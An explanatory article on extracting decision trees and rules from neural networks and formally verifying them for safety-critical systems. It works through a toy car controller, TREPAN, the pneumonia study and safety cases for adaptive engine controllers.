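# Explaining and verifying neural networks with decision trees and formal logic in safety-critical systems

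## Networks, decision trees, formulas and safety cases

A neural network is a function built from many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes on a number. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a body of examples. Neural networks do well at control and diagnosis, but nobody can tell from a network's weights how it will act in a situation outside its training examples. A symbolic model, such as a decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a logical formula, consists of separate conditions that a person can read and a program can analyze. Researchers have been combining networks with symbolic models since the late 1980s, at first to explain the networks and later also to replace them or prove properties of them. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first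 method for extracting rules from a network to 1988.

This work is commonly called neuro-symbolic AI, a term people use loosely. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of 273 studies, sorts the field by when symbols are introduced. Extraction derives a symbolic description from a network after training, injection builds known rules into the training, and hybrid systems run neural and symbolic parts together. The review also covers formal verification, which uses logic to prove that a network obeys a rule. In this broad sense, neuro-symbolic AI includes both a decision tree fitted to a network's outputs and a proof about a network that contains no symbols when it runs.

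### A network and a tree with two inputs

Take an invented speed controller for a car. Its inputs are the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle ahead, from 0 to 60 metres, and the car's speed *v*, from 0 to 30 metres per second. It has two hidden units, both of them ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*). The whole network is three lines of arithmetic:

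- *h*₁ = ReLU(*d* − 2*v*)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(20 − *d*)
- *a* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The car accelerates when *a* is above zero and otherwise holds its speed or brakes. The unit *h*₁ is active when the car is more than two seconds from the obstacle at its present speed, and *h*₂ is active when the obstacle is closer than 20 metres. Each unit is either active or inactive, which gives four combinations, and within each combination the output is a linear expression.

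| Inputs | Active units | Output *a* |
|---|---|---|
| *d* < 20 and *d* > 2*v* | both | 2*d* − 2*v* − 20 |
| *d* < 20 and *d* ≤ 2*v* | *h*₂ | *d* − 20 |
| *d* ≥ 20 and *d* > 2*v* | *h*₁ | *d* − 2*v* |
| *d* ≥ 20 and *d* ≤ 2*v* | neither | 0 |

Plotted over *d* and *v*, the output is a surface of four flat pieces that meet along their edges. Such a function is piecewise linear, and every ReLU network computes one, however large the network is. The number of pieces can double with each added unit.

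A decision tree reaches its output through a series of tests. The first test sends the input down one of two branches, where another test may follow, until the path ends at a leaf that holds the answer. Each path from top to leaf is an if-then rule. A tree for the same car might have three leaves, and so three rules:

- if *d* < 20, do not accelerate;
- if *d* ≥ 20 and *v* < 20, accelerate;
- if *d* ≥ 20 and *v* ≥ 20, do not accelerate.

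Exactly one of the three rules applies to any input, and a driver could check them all in a few seconds. The tree's small size makes this easy as much as its form does. Stan and colleagues warn that symbolic form alone does not make a model interpretable; the number of conditions also matters, and so does whether they use concepts the reader knows. For example, nobody can read a symbolic tree that has ten thousand leaves and tests single pixels.

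The tree and the network also disagree on some inputs. At *d* = 30 and *v* = 18, the tree's output is "accelerate" but the network's is 0. When the car is standing still 12 metres from an obstacle, the tree's output is "do not accelerate" but the network's is 4, so the car accelerates.

### From a sentence to a proof

"If an obstacle is near, never accelerate" is a reasonable requirement for this controller, but a computer cannot check it until someone defines its terms. Suppose "near" means 10 metres or less. The requirement then becomes a formula: for every *d* and *v* in range, if *d* ≤ 10 then *a* ≤ 0. A precise statement of what a system must or must not do is called a specification. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) splits such a property into a precondition on the input (*d* ≤ 10), an assignment that ties the output to the network (*a* is what the network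 computes from *d* and *v*), and a postcondition on the output (*a* ≤ 0).

Testing cannot settle the matter because there are infinitely many pairs of distance and speed, but an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can. This program decides whether any values make a formula of logic and arithmetic true, so an engineer first has to turn the network into a formula. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) devotes a chapter to this step. The weighted sums become equations, and each ReLU becomes an either-or statement. For example, if *x*₁ stands for *d* − 2*v*, then either *x*₁ > 0 and *h*₁ = *x*₁, or *x*₁ ≤ 0 and *h*₁ = 0.

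The engineer then adds the *negation* of the property, *d* ≤ 10 and *a* > 0, and runs the solver on all the constraints together. Any solution is a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the property. If the solver establishes that no solution exists, the property holds for every input in range. The method therefore works only if the negation can be written in the solver's language, a condition that *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) states.

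For the toy car, the proof is short enough to do by hand. If *d* ≤ 10, then 20 − *d* is positive, so *h*₂ is active and equals 20 − *d*. If *h*₁ is inactive, the output is *d* − 20, which is at most −10. If *h*₁ is active, the output is 2*d* − 2*v* − 20, which is at most 0 because *d* is at most 10 and *v* is at least 0. Neither case allows *a* > 0, so the property holds.

If "near" means 12 metres, the case with both units active has a solution at *d* = 12 and *v* = 0, where *a* = 4. This is the stationary car from above, and one such input is enough to refute the property.

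Two units are easy to verify, but the problem gets harder as units are added. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the difficulty to ReLUs, each of which adds a choice between two cases. *Reluplex* (2017) notes that a solver that simply goes through every combination may face 2ⁿ of them for *n* units. For 30 units, that is about a billion. The paper then presents a solver that defers much of this case splitting.

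Verification tools also differ in soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if whatever it proves is true, and complete if it settles every question given enough time. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) treats soundness as a requirement on all formal methods, but adds that tools are often sound only for an idealised program, such as one that computes with exact real numbers when the actual machine rounds. The toy proof has no margin, since the output reaches exactly 0 at *d* = 10 and *v* = 0. In a larger network with equally little margin, rounding could push the program's output above zero even though the proof about the real-number network is correct.

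### Surrogates and how to get them

The three-leaf tree above is a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate a network. A surrogate is usually judged by its fidelity, the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which it gives the same output as the network. Accuracy instead compares the surrogate's outputs with the right answers. A surrogate that copies the network's mistakes gains fidelity but loses accuracy, which is appropriate when the goal is to understand the network.

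The tree's fidelity to the network depends on the distribution of inputs, so a fidelity figure means little unless that distribution is stated. If every combination of distance and speed is equally likely, the three-leaf tree and the network agree on whether to accelerate for 86% of inputs. They agree on 92% of inputs below 10 metres per second and 83% above 20 metres per second.

The standard vocabulary for obtaining such models comes from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). El Mekkaoui and colleagues summarise its taxonomy as describing an extraction method along five dimensions: the form of the rules, how much of the network's internal structure the method uses, whether it works with other architectures and training methods, the quality of the rules, and the computation required. Quality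 covers fidelity, accuracy, consistency between training runs, and the size of the rule set.

Most later surveys sort methods by how much of the network's internals they use. Pedagogical extraction uses only the network's inputs and outputs. For the toy car, a program would feed in many pairs of *d* and *v*, record whether the network's output is above zero, and fit a tree to the results. Because the procedure doesn't use the weights, it works on any model, an advantage that *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) points out.

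Decompositional extraction works from the network's units and weights. For the toy network, it would derive one rule for each unit (*h*₁ is active if *d* > 2*v*, *h*₂ is active if *d* < 20) and then combine them into rules from input to output, such as "if *d* ≥ 20 and *d* > 2*v*, accelerate". El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that these methods assume units whose values are discrete after training. The toy network does not fit this assumption well, because when both units are active the decision depends on how large each unit's value is. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) says that decompositional methods in general describe the network more accurately, but need a lot of computation and scale poorly to large networks. Andrews and colleagues also included mixed methods, called eclectic, which use knowledge of the weights to help an ordinary rule learner.

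### Four uses of a symbolic model

For safety, how people use a symbolic model matters more than how a method obtains it. There are four possible uses, and a proof applies to a different object in nearly every one.

A symbolic model can imitate a neural network. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a network and grows a decision tree that approximates it. Proving that the tree has a property does not prove that the network has it. In the toy car example, the three-leaf tree obeys the rule "never accelerate within 12 metres", as its first leaf shows, but the network breaks it. Higher fidelity would shrink the region where the two disagree but would not help locate that region, which may be exactly where the hazard is. The same problem arises in ordinary software. Urban and Miné observe that when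 a user checks a simplified model of a program, the guarantees hold for the model and not for the original system.

If the engineers install the decision tree in the car instead of the network, a proof about the tree applies directly to the controller that drives the car. The network is used only to train the tree, so its faults matter only where the tree has learned them. However, a tree small enough to analyse may drive worse than the network.

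A symbolic model can also match the network exactly on every input. *NN2Rules* (2022) completely decomposes a network into a list of rules that always agrees with it, and *Towards Interpretable ANNs* converts a ReLU network into an equivalent decision tree. For the toy car, the table of four pieces is already such a tree. It tests whether *d* < 20, then whether *d* > 2*v*, and has the matching linear expression at each leaf. Anything proved about an exact copy is also true of the network, and vice versa. Urban and Miné describe the same arrangement for compilers in aviation, where verifying a program's source code does not count for the binary that flies unless the translation between them is also certified. An exact copy can be large, since it may need a leaf for every piece of the network, and pruning it for readability leaves a tree that only approximates the network.

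The remaining use of a formula is to state what the network must do. The formula "if *d* ≤ 10 then *a* ≤ 0" does not describe how the network computes its output, and many different networks satisfy it. A proof that a network satisfies the formula applies to the network itself, not to a surrogate. The formula may still fail to capture what its writer meant by "near", and it does not cover situations the writer did not think of.

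Proving that a network meets a specification is also different from training it to do so. Belle, Benedikt and colleagues (2025) give the example in *Logic and Neural Networks* of a self-driving car that should always stop completely when facing a human. Training can penalise violations of this rule, but they point out that it minimises a combined penalty for data and constraints, which does not guarantee that the trained network will follow the rule.

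### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a claim about the whole system, for instance that the toy car's speed control is acceptably safe on dry motorways. It then lists the hazards, such as accelerating towards an obstacle, and breaks the claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. For the toy car, these are that the distance sensor is accurate to within a stated number of metres, that the network never commands acceleration when *d* ≤ 10, that the software on board computes the same function as the network in the proof, and that the brakes respond in time. The case must give evidence for each smaller claim and the reasoning that leads from them to the overall claim, so that a reviewer can challenge that reasoning.

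The solver proves only one of these claims. Suppose the sensor can read up to two metres too far. The network may then receive *d* = 12 for an obstacle 10 metres away, in which case a stationary car will accelerate towards it. The proof for 10 metres is still correct, but the safety case requires the property to hold for 12 metres, and it does not.

A good average score on a test set is not nearly enough for such an argument. Suppose the rule that matters is the one for 12 metres. The toy network breaks it on a small triangle of inputs that covers one part in 900 of the input range. A test of 1,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random from that range has about a one in three chance of finding no violations. If it finds one or two, the network still scores around 99.9%, because an average gives an error in front of an obstacle the same weight as an error on an open road. Even a perfect score on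 1,000 random inputs shows only, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, and that bound holds only if the car meets the same mix of situations on the road as in the test.

Testing is still necessary. According to Urban and Miné, the verification of aircraft software long relied on massive test campaigns and expert reviews, and a revision of the governing standard in the 2010s also allowed formal proof. Proofs have taken over part of that work, such as some of the testing of individual functions. Somebody still has to measure whether the toy car's sensor is accurate in spray at 30 metres per second.

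## Decision trees extracted by querying a network: TREPAN and its successors

TREPAN is an early and much-cited method of pedagogical extraction. When Craven and Shavlik published it, many rule-extraction methods worked only for networks with a particular architecture or training procedure. TREPAN needs only the training data and a trained network that it can run on new inputs. Craven and Shavlik treat extraction as an ordinary learning problem in which the correct label for any input is the network's output. A tree learner is normally limited to the examples already collected, but TREPAN can generate new inputs at any point and label them by running the network.

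### How TREPAN grows a tree

The program first runs the network on every training example and replaces the original labels with the network's outputs. The tree starts as a single leaf. The program then repeatedly picks a leaf, turns it into a test and adds a branch for each outcome.

Most tree learners finish one branch before they start the next. TREPAN instead expands the node with the highest score, where

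score = reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the estimated fraction of all inputs that arrive at a node, and fidelity is the estimated share of those inputs on which the tree agrees with the network. TREPAN scores each node by reach × (1 − fidelity), which is the estimated fraction of all inputs that arrive at the node and are classified differently by the tree and the network. A node with reach 0.4 and fidelity 0.8 scores 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. A node with reach 0.1 and fidelity 0.5 scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so TREPAN expands it later, even though the tree disagrees with the network on half the inputs there.

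This order makes good use of a small tree but neglects rare situations. If one input in a thousand reaches a node, that node scores at most 0.001, even when the tree and the network disagree on all of those inputs. If the tree's size is limited, the program may never expand that node. In a speed controller, the node could cover the case of a stationary car close to an obstacle.

To choose a test, TREPAN needs inputs that reach the node. An ordinary tree learner runs short of them quickly: if 303 patients spread evenly over the 16 branches at depth four, each branch holds about 19. TREPAN adds generated inputs, and Craven and Shavlik had it use at least 1,000 inputs for each split. It draws each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path to that node. Because it draws the features separately, it can generate a patient with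 a combination of measurements that no real patient would have, and the network's output for that patient still influences the choice of test.

The tests themselves take the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold". For instance, "at least 2 of *a*, not-*b* and *c*" is true if *a* holds and *b* does not, if *a* and *c* both hold, or if *c* holds and *b* does not. Such tests suit neural networks, whose units also add up evidence and compare the total with a threshold. The program finds them by a greedy search:

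1. It picks the single condition that best separates the network's classes at the node.
2. It tries adding another condition, either keeping *m* the same or raising it by one.
3. It keeps a change if the new test separates the classes better, and stops when no change helps.

Craven and Shavlik don't allow two of these "at least *m*" tests on the same path to share a feature. Without that restriction, generating an input that satisfies every test on the path could become a hard logic problem.

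Two rules limit the tree's growth. First, a node becomes a permanent leaf when the network gives nearly all inputs there the same class. The paper's settings require 95% confidence that this share is at least 95%, so the network may still assign a different class to up to about one in twenty of a leaf's inputs. Second, the user sets a maximum tree size, which was 15 internal nodes in the experiments.

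### Results on four data sets

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one layer of hidden units. One data set concerns heart disease, and another the votes of members of the US Congress. In the others, the task is to find promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, or regions that code for proteins. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from data, and ID2-of-3, which does the same with "at least *m*" tests. All figures in the table are percentages of test examples, except the counts of features and examples.

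| Data set | Features | Examples | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 303 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 57 | 468 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein coding | 64 | 20,000 | 94.1 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Voting | 15 | 435 | 92.2 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

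TREPAN's trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than the trees learned directly from data, and the latter difference was statistically significant on every problem except promoters. They were also small, averaging 10 internal nodes for protein coding, compared with 155 for C4.5's trees. Craven and Shavlik used size as a proxy for comprehensibility, which they considered hard to measure directly, so the experiments do not establish that people understood the trees.

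Fidelity was lowest on the promoter task. The task has only two classes, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, one of them is right. The three percentages therefore imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on about 5.7% of test examples. The network was wrong on 9.4% in all, so the tree gave the right answer in about three out of five cases where the network failed. Someone who studied the tree to learn about the network's mistakes would have missed most of them. By the same calculation, the tree was right in about one in six of the network's failures on the voting data.

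### The pneumonia study

The best-known case in which readable rules kept a neural network out of use did not involve extraction at all. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), describe a project of the mid-1990s that set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would admit patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one data set, a network achieved an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a weighted contribution from each feature. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived.)

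The researchers had also trained a rule learner on pneumonia data, and one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than in the general population. But a model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would send asthmatic patients home, even though their lower death rate was a result of being admitted.

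The rule learner found the asthma rule in the data, and the researchers concluded that the network must have learned it too. This inference was reasonable, but nobody extracted the rule from the network. The direct check would have been to run the network on the same patient records with asthma switched on and off.

The researchers could have dealt with asthma by, for example, removing the feature or retraining the network without asthmatic patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, they rejected the network because they had no way of knowing what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the researchers could correct that by changing a single weight.

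Later work suggests that the worry was justified. Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's data sets, training a new model on 9,847 of its 14,199 patients and testing it on the other 4,352. Their model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect and edit each part. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, possibly for the same reason. In a 2017 abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana writes that the 1990s network had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease as well. The rule learner had produced no rules about either.

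Testing accuracy on held-out patients would not have revealed this pattern, because those patients had received the same care as the ones in the training data. A fidelity score would not have revealed it either, since a faithful surrogate reproduces the pattern. Someone had to read the rule and know how hospitals treat asthma. Whether the pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. In his lecture slides, Caruana (2022) says the unedited model is good for health insurers, who want to predict outcomes under existing care, but needs repair before it is used to guide treatment.

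### Soft decision trees

TREPAN's data sets had at most 64 features. Images have hundreds or thousands, and a test on a single pixel is of little use. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, therefore changed what happens at each node. As *A Survey of Techniques All Classifiers Can Learn from Deep Networks* (2019) describes the design, each internal node *i* has a filter *w*ᵢ, which assigns a weight to every input, and a bias *b*ᵢ. The node sends the input *x* down one branch with probability

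*p*ᵢ(*x*) = σ(β(*w*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ))

and down the other with the remaining probability. Here σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the choice comes to a plain yes or no. Each leaf holds a probability for every class. Because small changes to the filters make small changes to the output, the tree can learn by gradual adjustment of its weights, as a neural network does.

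Frosst and Hinton tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A convolutional network classified 99.21% of the test images correctly, while a soft tree of depth eight trained on the true labels reached at most 94.45%. Training the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions raised its accuracy to 96.76%. This recovered about half the difference, but the tree still made roughly four times as many errors as the network.

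The readability of such a tree is also debatable. A complete tree of depth eight has 255 internal nodes, each with a filter of 784 weights, or about 200,000 weights in all. A person can follow one image down its most probable path and look at the eight filters as pictures, but cannot check the whole tree the way one checks a short list of rules.

Soft splits have since been used in local surrogates, which imitate a model only near one input. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fits different surrogates to networks with increasing numbers of hidden layers, on five data sets. Ordinary trees followed the networks less closely as depth increased, which the paper attributes to their splitting on one feature at a time. Soft trees stayed closer to the networks.

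### Rule extraction in 2025 and 2026

Many methods still follow TREPAN's basic procedure of labelling data with the model's outputs and fitting a tree. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) does this for a model that classifies the nodes of a graph, then joins the leaves for each class into one logical formula. Tree learning has also improved, with solvers that search for the best possible tree of a given size. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that these solvers can also produce surrogates when trained on the model's outputs instead of the true labels.

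Even with a better search, there is a trade-off between a tree's size and its fidelity. In an example in *ReasonX* (2026), a tree of depth three agrees with a more complex model (an ensemble of trees, not a neural network) on 92.1% of held-out cases. A deeper tree would agree more often, but its rules would be longer.

Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, in *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), show how short the rule lists can get. They fitted a tree to a network that classifies breast tumours as benign or malignant and obtained 14 rules, which were 89% accurate, compared with 94% for the network. Removing three rules raised the list's accuracy to 92%, and a final list of four rules was also 92% accurate. For a network that predicts diabetes, eight rules were 73% accurate, compared with 77% for the network.

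Choosing rules by accuracy makes the list a better classifier but not necessarily a better description of the network, since a rule that lowers accuracy may correctly describe one of the network's mistakes. Alsowail and colleagues also turn the rules back into a network-like program and point out that it cannot make a prediction outside them. This guarantee does not extend to the original network, which they say the rules do not represent exactly.

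Other researchers use the network's internals as well as its outputs, and there is a theoretical reason to do so. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) observes that learning a decision tree is computationally hard even for a learner that can make queries. The paper gives an algorithm that extracts a tree in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, if the network's internal values encode the tree's paths in a suitably simple way.

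NeuroLogic is a practical method of this kind that Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) designed for large modern networks, including transformers, the architecture behind language models. It works in three stages.

1. **Finding hidden predicates.** The user picks a layer of the network. For each unit in that layer and each class, the program looks for the threshold that best separates inputs of the class from all others. It rates a threshold by its purity: the share of the class's inputs at or above the threshold plus the share of other inputs below it. If 95% of the class is above and 90% of the rest is below, the purity is 1.85 out of a possible 2. The units with the highest purity become yes-or-no conditions, which Geng and colleagues call hidden predicates.
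2. **Building rules.** The program records which predicates are true for each example of the class. Every distinct pattern becomes one alternative in a long either-or rule, and a decision tree learner then condenses this into something shorter.
3. **Grounding.** A condition such as "unit 57 is above 0.8" means nothing to a reader, so the program looks for an equivalent in terms of the input. For tables of data, it fits a formula or a small tree that predicts when the predicate is true. For text, it masks a keyword and checks whether the predicate switches from true to false.

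On four small benchmarks, NeuroLogic's rules agreed with the network on 90.3% to 92.7% of inputs. The rules from CGXPLAIN, an earlier method, agreed with it more often on three of the four. NeuroLogic's main advantages were speed and shorter rule sets. On one data set it took 6 seconds, compared with 463 for CGXPLAIN, and on another it needed 6 clauses, compared with 392 for another method, ECLAIRE.

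Geng and colleagues also applied it to DistilBERT, a small transformer that they used to sort Twitter posts into four emotions. The rules were 80.58% accurate and the network 80.59%, but similar accuracy is only weak evidence of fidelity. Each model is wrong on about 19% of posts, so they could disagree on as many as 39% if their errors never overlapped. The real figure is probably much lower, because the rules use the network's own units.

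Grounding can reduce accuracy. Geng and colleagues started from an MNIST network with 97.64% test accuracy. Rules over its hidden units reached 89.38%, with an average of more than 1,600 alternatives for each digit. Accuracy fell to 83.44% when they expressed the predicates in terms of pixels. Applying the rules over hidden units requires running the network, because only the network can compute whether a predicate is true.

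### Rudin's objection and the replies

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this line of work has the wrong aim. An explanation that agreed with the network on every input would make the network unnecessary, and any other explanation is wrong on some inputs. An explanation with 90% fidelity is wrong for one input in ten, and a user who sees only the explanation cannot tell which inputs those are. Rudin concludes that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable in the first place.

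Corbett-Clark's *Explanation from Neural Networks* (1998), an Oxford thesis part-funded by Rolls Royce, already listed "a lack of equivalence between the network and the explanation" among the defects of existing methods. In his own method, he accepts rules that may leave part of the input space unexplained.

Rudin illustrates the harm with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and took this as evidence that COMPAS itself was biased. Rudin points out that COMPAS seems to depend on age in a way the simple model could not represent, so the apparent effect of race may have come from the approximation. (ProPublica also compared error rates between races directly, which requires no surrogate.) How COMPAS works is secret, so outsiders cannot easily settle the question.

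High fidelity can also mislead because a surrogate can match a network closely but miss whatever made it better than a simple model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found such surrogates for networks that predict a number. In several cases the surrogate predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. There is less evidence on how surrogates affect the people who read them. Stan and colleagues found few studies with human subjects.

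Rudin's alternative worked well for pneumonia. On the test patients, Caruana and colleagues' editable model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model performed almost as well as the network. On handwritten digits, the soft tree made more errors than the network, so choosing a readable model there means accepting lower accuracy.

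The main reply to Rudin is that an explanation can be useful without being right everywhere, if people treat it as a source of suspicions to check on the network. Suppose an engineer reads the three-leaf tree for the toy car and notices that it makes the car accelerate when travelling at 19 metres per second with an obstacle 20 metres ahead, about one second away. The engineer can quickly check this serious fault by running the network on the same input. The network outputs 0, so the fault is only in the tree. An output above zero would have revealed a real fault in the network, regardless of the tree's overall fidelity. Engineers have to repeat the check whenever the network is retrained, because the old tree may no longer match it. Stan and colleagues list this "surrogate drift" among the pitfalls of deploying such methods.

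This reply justifies using a surrogate to find faults, but not to rule them out. An engineer would find nothing in the same tree to suggest testing the network on the stationary car 12 metres from an obstacle. The objection is weaker when the tree itself is the controller, as with VIPER, a method that trains a tree to replace a network.

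## Rules as evidence in a safety case: engine and flight control

An extracted tree can help an engineer find faults in a network, but a safety case also needs evidence that dangerous faults are absent. In the early 2000s, two groups of researchers tried to use rules as that evidence. Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly, at the University of York, designed a network made of readable rules and tried it on a simulated aircraft engine. Marjorie Darrah, Brian Taylor and colleagues, at the Institute for Scientific Research in West Virginia, extracted rules from a network in a NASA flight control project. Both networks were meant to keep learning in service, so they would later differ slightly from the versions reviewers had examined.

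### The York safety criteria

Neural networks were already in use in medicine, industrial control and defence, but mostly in advisory roles. Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, attribute this to the lack of a convincing safety argument. Earlier work had mostly tried to improve performance, for example by combining several networks developed in different ways. This can reduce the error on a test set, but it doesn't show what function each network computes. The UK military standard that Kurd and Kelly followed called for arguments from analysis as well as testing, and little analysis of neural networks was available.

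Their criteria list what such an argument would have to establish. The criteria are written in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram for safety cases. The top goal, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its safety-critical context. G1 depends on four further goals.

| Goal | Claim about the network | Evidence that Kurd and Kelly suggest |
|---|---|---|
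| G2 | It computes the intended function, or part of it | Analysis of its units and weights |
| G3 | Its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable | Constraints on learning, taken from hazard analysis |
| G4 | It tolerates faults in its inputs | Detecting and suppressing faulty inputs |
| G5 | It does not create hazardous outputs | Monitors or bounds on the output |

G3 is mainly about learning. If the toy car's network retrained itself on motorway driving, it might forget what it had learned about stationary cars, and G3 rules this out. For G4, a fault is any input outside the specified set, such as a distance of −5 metres. Kurd and Kelly treat G4 as optional because it depends on the application.

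G5 is the easiest to meet without understanding the network. A separate program could block acceleration whenever the sensor reads 12 metres or less, and that bound would hold whatever the network's output. But a network that never accelerates also satisfies G5, so the argument still needs G2.

Kurd and Kelly allow the network to compute only part of the intended function if engineers have identified and dealt with the hazards of that part. This matters because engineers often choose a neural network when nobody can write down the whole function, so there is no complete specification to compare the network with.

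### Whether G2 requires a look inside the network

Kurd and Kelly judge that pedagogical extraction cannot satisfy G2, because it treats the network as a black box. They think decompositional analysis might, especially if the network is designed so that an engineer can interpret each parameter.

The first half of this judgement is right for most controllers, because a finite number of queries cannot establish with certainty how a controller behaves on the inputs between them. A tree that TREPAN fits to those queries has the same limitation.

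Black-box tests can sometimes prove a property without access to the weights. If the toy car's two sensors could each report only 256 different values, 65,536 runs would cover every possible input. Tests can also prove a property of a continuous function if the engineer knows how fast its output can change. The toy network's output changes by at most 2 per metre of distance and 2 per metre per second of speed. Suppose the engineer runs the network at every whole number of metres from 0 to 8 and every whole speed from 0 to 30, and the highest output in these 279 runs is −4. Any other input in this range is within half a metre and half a metre per second of a tested one, so its output is at most −2, and the car never accelerates within 8 metres of an obstacle. This second proof does need some knowledge of the network's internals, because the limit on the rate of change comes from the weights.

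The second half of the judgement is weaker. A method can read every weight and still produce rules that only approximate the network, as with the NASA rules described below. A solver can prove a property from the weights without interpreting any unit. G2 depends on whether the result holds for every input. Showing this usually requires looking inside the network, but looking inside is not enough to guarantee it.

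### A network made of fuzzy rules

Kurd and Kelly's own solution was a network that engineers could analyse from the start, which they called a "safety critical artificial neural network", or SCANN. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) defines it as a constrained form of an existing design, the fuzzy self-organising map. A self-organising map spreads its units over the training data so that each unit represents a group of similar inputs. In the fuzzy version, each unit is an if-then rule whose condition can hold to a degree. For example, a temperature might be "hot" to degree 0.3.

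Take an invented rule for an engine controller: if the turbine is hot, set the fuel flow to 60% of its maximum. "Hot" holds to degree 0 at 800 °C, rises steadily to 1 at 900 °C and falls back to 0 at 1,000 °C. A neighbouring rule sets the flow to 90% if the turbine is warm, which holds fully at 800 °C and not at all from 900 °C. Fuzzy controllers commonly take a weighted average of their rules:

output = (α₁*s*₁ + α₂*s*₂ + …) / (α₁ + α₂ + …)

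Here α is the degree to which a rule's condition holds, and *s* is the rule's own output. At 850 °C both conditions hold to degree 0.5, so the fuel flow is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 90 = 75%.

Learning adjusts these numbers. A worn engine needs more fuel for the same thrust, so learning will tend to raise the 60 over the years. Suppose a hazard analysis finds that a flow above 70% at 900 °C could damage the turbine. The engineers then cap the "hot" rule's output at 70. If the data would push it to 78, the program keeps it at 70. No other rule applies at 900 °C, so the flow at that temperature can never exceed 70%, whatever the network learns.

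At 850 °C the limit is higher, because the "warm" rule has half the weight. If that rule has a ceiling of 95%, the flow can reach 82.5%. A weighted average never exceeds the largest number in it, so a ceiling on every rule limits the flow at every temperature where some rule applies. The engineers also have to restrict how learning changes the conditions, because if "warm" could extend beyond 900 °C, the flow could exceed 70% at those temperatures.

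This short argument covers every version of the network that learning can produce. A solver's proof covers only one fixed set of weights and would have to be repeated after each change.

A ceiling addresses only some of the ways a network can fail. The York group's list of failure modes includes a wrong output for a valid input, a sudden jump in the output, a safe output that learning turns into a hazardous one, and a missing output. In the example, the overlap between "warm" and "hot" prevents a jump because the fuel flow moves gradually from 90% to 60%. An output would be missing at any temperature where no rule applies, so the engineers have to check that the rules cover the whole range. Each rule also needs a floor, because an engine can stop if it gets too little fuel. The flow could still be wrong within all these limits, and G2 would still need separate evidence.

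### The gas turbine study

Kurd and Kelly applied the design to jet engine control in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (2005). Because engines degrade with use, Kurd and Kelly expected a controller that adapts to the degradation to be more cost-efficient than a conventional one. The paper describes a development process for the controller with safety analysis at each stage.

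In the York group's process, experts first write their knowledge as rules, and a program turns the rules into a network. A first round of training can change the rules and add new ones. The engineers then extract the rules, look for hazards, set limits on further changes to them and put them back into the network. A second round of training can adjust the rules only within those limits and may continue while the engine is in service.

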